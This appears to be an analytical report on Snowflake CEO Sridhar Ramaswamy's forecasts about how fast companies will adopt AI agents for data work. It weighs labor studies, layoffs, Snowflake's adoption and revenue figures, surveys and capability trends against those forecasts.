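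Ramaswamy could still be right that a good young hire adapts faster, because the payroll data measure how many young people have jobs, not how well they do them. But the finding should concern data teams, because junior analysts often learn the company's data by handling the simple requests that agents can most easily take over.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, found much smaller effects. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to employment records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, with no significant effect on earnings or hours. Those chatbots were much weaker than the agents of 2026, so the result may be out of date. Neither study was specifically about data analysts.

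Layoff announcements are harder to interpret, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In April 2026 Snapchat's parent company cut about 1,000 jobs, 16% of its staff, and cited rapid advances in AI. TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue* (2026) reported that the company was also facing more competition and trying to become profitable, so an outsider can't tell how many of the cuts were due to AI. The State of AI cites an analysis by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of large enterprises reported staff cuts after starting automation projects. Gartner found no correlation between the cuts and the return on AI. The charge that AI is an excuse partly fits Blandina's layoffs, since the headcount target already existed when he turned it into a push for AI. It fits the documentation cuts less well, because the company publicly explained them as strategy and its chief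 executive brought up AI afterwards.

### From time saved to finished work

Saving time on one task can have only a modest effect on a company's output. Clover, a payments company and Snowflake customer, told SiliconANGLE that a simple software change now takes half a day instead of two to three weeks, but it gave no figure for how much more finished software it delivers.

In data work, the productivity gain from an agent depends on how much of the job is writing the query. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to answer a manager's question. Writing the query takes two hours, and the other eight go to settling what the manager means, checking the result and explaining it. An agent that writes the query instantly saves 20% of the analyst's time. To save 60% or 70%, it would also have to do at least half of the other work.

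This arithmetic applies less well to managers who never had an analyst to ask. If an agent answers a question that would otherwise have gone unanswered, it takes no work from anyone. The gain then depends on whether the manager makes a better decision, which Ramaswamy's figures for hours saved don't measure.

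## How fast companies will adopt agents

In May 2025 Ramaswamy forecast that companies' adoption of AI would be "slow and steady", led by simple applications that could show real value (Semafor, *‘This stuff needs to become real’*, 2025). He gave no number or date, so nobody can score the forecast as simply right or wrong. But he gave reasons, and a month later he described the order in which he expected things to happen.

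### Why he expected it to be slow

Ramaswamy told Semafor that too many executives were still "shopping for AI". He compared them to someone who enjoys buying something online and then wonders whether they will have to return it. He wanted chief executives to make their teams show what AI could do with real examples, which he said was the biggest thing most of them were not doing. Snowflake would send a team to a customer for half a day to build something with the customer's own data.

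In January 2025 Ramaswamy told Evans (2025), in *AI Euphoria Without AI ROI Spells Trouble, Says Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy*, that many companies had already made lots of AI prototypes and held "demo days". They were now asking how to make the technology work at scale, reliably and without great expense. A prototype can easily fail to meet one of those three requirements.

Building a prototype takes less time than preparing it for use across a company. Ramaswamy told the New York Stock Exchange's podcast, Inside the ICE House, that a customer could make a chatbot on Snowflake in ten minutes and then decide whether to give it to the whole company. Before releasing it that widely, the company has to write definitions, check access rules and test the answers. In December 2025 he told investors about customers who had connected their tables directly to a model and found that it didn't work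 very well, according to the transcript of Snowflake's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

Old systems also slow adoption. Ramaswamy told CRN in June 2025 that a lot of data sits in systems that work well enough until someone wants to combine it with data from elsewhere, and that moving it out has been "long and painful". On the December call he said the industry was "super-early" with migrations. He cited Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, who thought companies were perhaps 15% to 20% of the way through moving old systems off their own premises. If that is right, many agents can reach only part of their company's records.

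Finally, Snowflake's 3,000 salespeople had to learn about AI. Ramaswamy said they sometimes had to pitch it to experts who knew far more about it than they did. He didn't think that many people could learn something new overnight, so he set up a team of AI specialists to help with early pitches.

### Small projects that repay their cost

Ramaswamy told CRN that the first thing he tells customers about AI is to "only launch ROI-positive products", meaning ones that return more than they cost. He also advises them to proceed gradually and pick limited tasks, according to the technology site devby's article *Snowflake CEO*. He no longer accepts rigid multi-year plans, because the technology changes too fast.

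A company often can't know what return an agent will bring until people have used it. The rule is therefore easier to follow with small projects, where a wrong guess costs little, than with software sold by the seat, where the customer pays for every employee before finding out who will use it. Ramaswamy gave Evans the example of an AI add-on at $20 per person per month for 10,000 employees, and said this came to about $2 million a month. It is actually $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million a year.

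By December 2026 Ramaswamy was describing a way to pay for agents out of existing budgets. *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), 金融界's Chinese account of that month's results call, reports him as saying that the money for CoWork comes mainly from the dashboard software it replaces. Snowflake had paid for its own sales agent, Raven, by dropping an expensive dashboard supplier.

### Five stages, and how far customers have got

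In June 2025, Ramaswamy told CRN what sequence he expected. The figures below for late 2026 come from 金融界's account of the call and cover the quarter that ended on 31 October.

1. **Faster queries and pipelines.** He called this the obvious place to start. By late 2026, 32% of Snowflake's users were using CoCo, its coding agent. Snowflake's AI migration tools played a part in 55% of migrations, up from 43% in the previous quarter.
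2. **Chatbots.** He said thousands of customers had already deployed them when he described the sequence.
3. **Agents that choose which data source to consult.** CoWork does this, and more than 8,500 accounts now have it.
4. **Agents that update other systems.** Around the turn of 2025 Snowflake was still exploring this. CoWork can now do it, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many customers let it.
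5. **Small applications made on demand.** Snowflake's App Runtime, now generally available, lets a team build and run a web application beside its data, with CoCo doing much of the building. Ramaswamy had imagined an employee making a small program inside Snowflake Intelligence to get one task done, which is a more casual kind of software.

Snowflake's products have therefore reached all five stages in some form, but most of the evidence of wide use concerns the first three. The stages have also overlapped, since Snowflake's newest cloud agents can repair a broken pipeline, a first-stage task, without help. The company was also testing "bots", agents that run permanently within limits the customer sets, with selected customers.

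One customer, the bus company Flix, has replaced a whole set of business software with CoWork. Its finance, marketing and operations teams now ask questions about the company's data in ordinary language. This is a large change for Flix, though most of the uses the account describes are still employees asking questions and getting answers.

### The bolder statements

Ramaswamy has often sounded less patient than "slow and steady" suggests. In January 2025 he told Evans that AI was an "accelerant" at every stage of data work, from collecting data to predicting the future with it. On Inside the ICE House he compared AI to the first smartphones, which divided life into a before and an after. According to the NYSE's own description of that interview, *Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy on Transforming AI & Powering the Data Cloud*, he saw 2025 as an "adapt or die" moment for businesses. He told the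 consulting firm McKinsey that AI would have a "fundamentally profound impact" on the cost of creating software.

In a September 2025 podcast episode, Superhuman AI's *The Maximum Threat Moment for AI* (2025), Ramaswamy explained why many leading software companies could disappear. The phrase "maximum threat moment" probably isn't his, since the episode's title and description use it without attributing it to him. In May 2026 he made a milder forecast, telling Herrera (2026), in *Snowflake CEO says monster quarter shows why software firms need new pricing*, that companies would keep buying major applications, but fewer of them, and would make more small ones for themselves.

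According to devby, Ramaswamy thinks that people who expect AI to bring universal prosperity and those who expect catastrophe are both probably wrong, and that AI is valuable for particular, limited tasks.

Most of these claims are compatible, because a technology can change what is possible in a year while companies take five to rearrange their data, contracts and habits around it. Software firms can be in trouble before their customers have changed anything, because investors act on what they expect. Herrera reported that fear of AI had already sharply lowered the share prices of many firms that sell software by subscription.

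*AI And Data Momentum* (Whiting, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ramaswamy told investors that every organisation must become an "agentic enterprise" to stay competitive, and do it "quickly, safely and cost-efficiently". This fits less well with a slow transition, although telling companies to hurry doesn't amount to predicting that they will. But in December he announced that the agentic enterprise had arrived, which is hard to reconcile with a slow transition unless it had gone much faster than he expected.

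### Whether scaling had hit a ceiling

In June 2025, Ramaswamy told CRN that people had once believed in "scaling laws", and that this approach "clearly hit a ceiling sometime last year". Scaling laws are measured patterns in which a model's errors fall predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used in training. Ramaswamy said attention had moved to post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. In one common form, the model attempts problems with checkable answers and developers reward the attempts that succeed. He still did not expect innovation to slow.

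He was right about that last part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, most of them in software. Models also improved quickly on company data, as the Spider 2.0 scores show.

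The word "ceiling" is harder to defend. Test scores measure finished models, so they can't separate the effect of a bigger first stage of training from that of post-training. But post-training uses computing power too, and OpenAI (2024) had already reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that its o1 model kept improving as the company used more computing power at this later stage. Ramaswamy had a point about where the new gains were coming from, but that didn't mean adding computing power had stopped working.

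This made weak models a less plausible reason for delay in his adoption forecast. The reasons he gave in 2025 were mostly about companies. Even with a better model, a bank still has to decide to move its records out of an old database.

### What Snowflake counts as adoption

When Snowflake Intelligence became generally available in November 2025, Snowflake announced that more than 1,000 customers had used it to deploy agents. The company gave two totals for those agents in the same press release: over 12,000 in the summary and over 15,000 in the main text. The larger figure is the better one to use because a footnote dates it to 24 October 2025. The smaller one is undated and may come from an earlier count.

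The larger total averages about 15 agents per customer. A count of deployed agents doesn't show how many employees used each one, how often, or whether anyone still used it a month later. Snowflake said customers had deployed the agents in the previous three months, when the product was still in public preview, so some may have been experiments.

Snowflake's own assistant for sales and marketing gives a better idea of how much employees use agents. According to the release, more than 6,000 employees at Snowflake, which makes the product, were actively using it and asking over 12,500 questions a week, or about two per person. Two good questions may save a salesperson hours, but an employee who does most of their data work through an agent would presumably ask far more.

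Later counts are higher but use different units. In December 2025 Snowflake reported 1,200 customers for Snowflake Intelligence. A year later, CoWork had 8,500 accounts and CoCo had more than 12,100, according to Wheatley's *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (2026). An account is a separate Snowflake environment, and a large customer can have several, so a growth rate can't be calculated from 1,200 customers and 8,500 accounts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Snowflake's CoWork Reaches 8,500 Accounts, Putting a Number on Its AI Growth* (2026) called the CoWork figure the first concrete one for adoption, but Snowflake had already reported customer counts.

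CoWork added more than 2,700 accounts in the quarter, so it had roughly 5,800 at the start and grew by almost half. People who came to Snowflake only through CoWork made up 21% of the growth in users, up from 5% the quarter before, and more of them now work outside data and technical teams. Ramaswamy had promised this spread to ordinary employees, and it is happening fairly quickly.

### Why use brings in the money

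Snowflake charges for computing power and, for AI, by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Ramaswamy told Herrera that the company has "to show value to make money" because it recognises revenue only when a customer uses its products.

Snowflake's AI revenue is better evidence of adoption than its count of agents. In December 2025 Ramaswamy said AI revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, and called this a direct signal of real use. Product revenue that quarter was $1.16 billion, or about $4.6 billion a year, so AI brought in about 2% of it. Yet Snowflake said AI had influenced half the value of the contracts it signed that quarter, so customers were buying with AI in mind well before they used much of it.

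An analyst on that call asked when the AI deals would go live. Ramaswamy said that Snowflake tracks the time from winning a project to putting it into use and that shortening it was a priority, but he didn't say how long it takes.

Revenue is also a flawed measure of adoption. Snowflake earns more from an agent that runs ten queries to answer a question than from one that runs a single query, though the customer is no better off. The 45% growth in product revenue, compared with 29% a year earlier, also includes plenty of storage and querying that involves no agent. AI work is less profitable for Snowflake than ordinary data work. Its adjusted gross margin on products fell from 76% to 72.6% in the year to October 2026, and management blamed the growing share of AI.

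### Surveys and two readings of the pace

McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* supports the slow start. McKinsey surveyed almost 2,000 people in June and July 2025, soon after Ramaswamy's forecast. It found that 23% said their organisation was expanding its use of an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting. In any single function, such as finance or marketing, no more than 10% said their organisation was expanding its use of agents. McKinsey sells advice about AI, so it has little reason to understate demand. However, the survey is well over a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

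Returns looked better in Snowflake's own April 2025 survey of 1,900 business and technology leaders, 92% of whom said their AI investments were already paying for themselves. Those who had measured the return reported an average of $1.41 for every dollar spent. These figures may be too high, because people seldom report that a project they backed has lost money. The survey also can't show how common adoption was, since all the respondents worked at organisations that already used AI. Their complaints are more convincing because they were otherwise enthusiastic, and 64% found it hard to combine data from different sources, which was one of Ramaswamy's reasons for expecting a slow pace.

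In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a general version of Ramaswamy's argument about migrations and sales staff. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Experienced forecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders, by contrast, had been slightly too optimistic.

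Todd's revenue figure matters more here than his figures for test scores because it measures what customers pay for. It suggests that "slow" was wrong for AI as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about agents that work on company data, since a business can spend heavily on coding tools for its engineers while its finance department still disagrees about what counts as revenue. For these agents, Ramaswamy was mostly right about the order of events, but CoWork's growth in autumn 2026 suggests he was too cautious about the speed.
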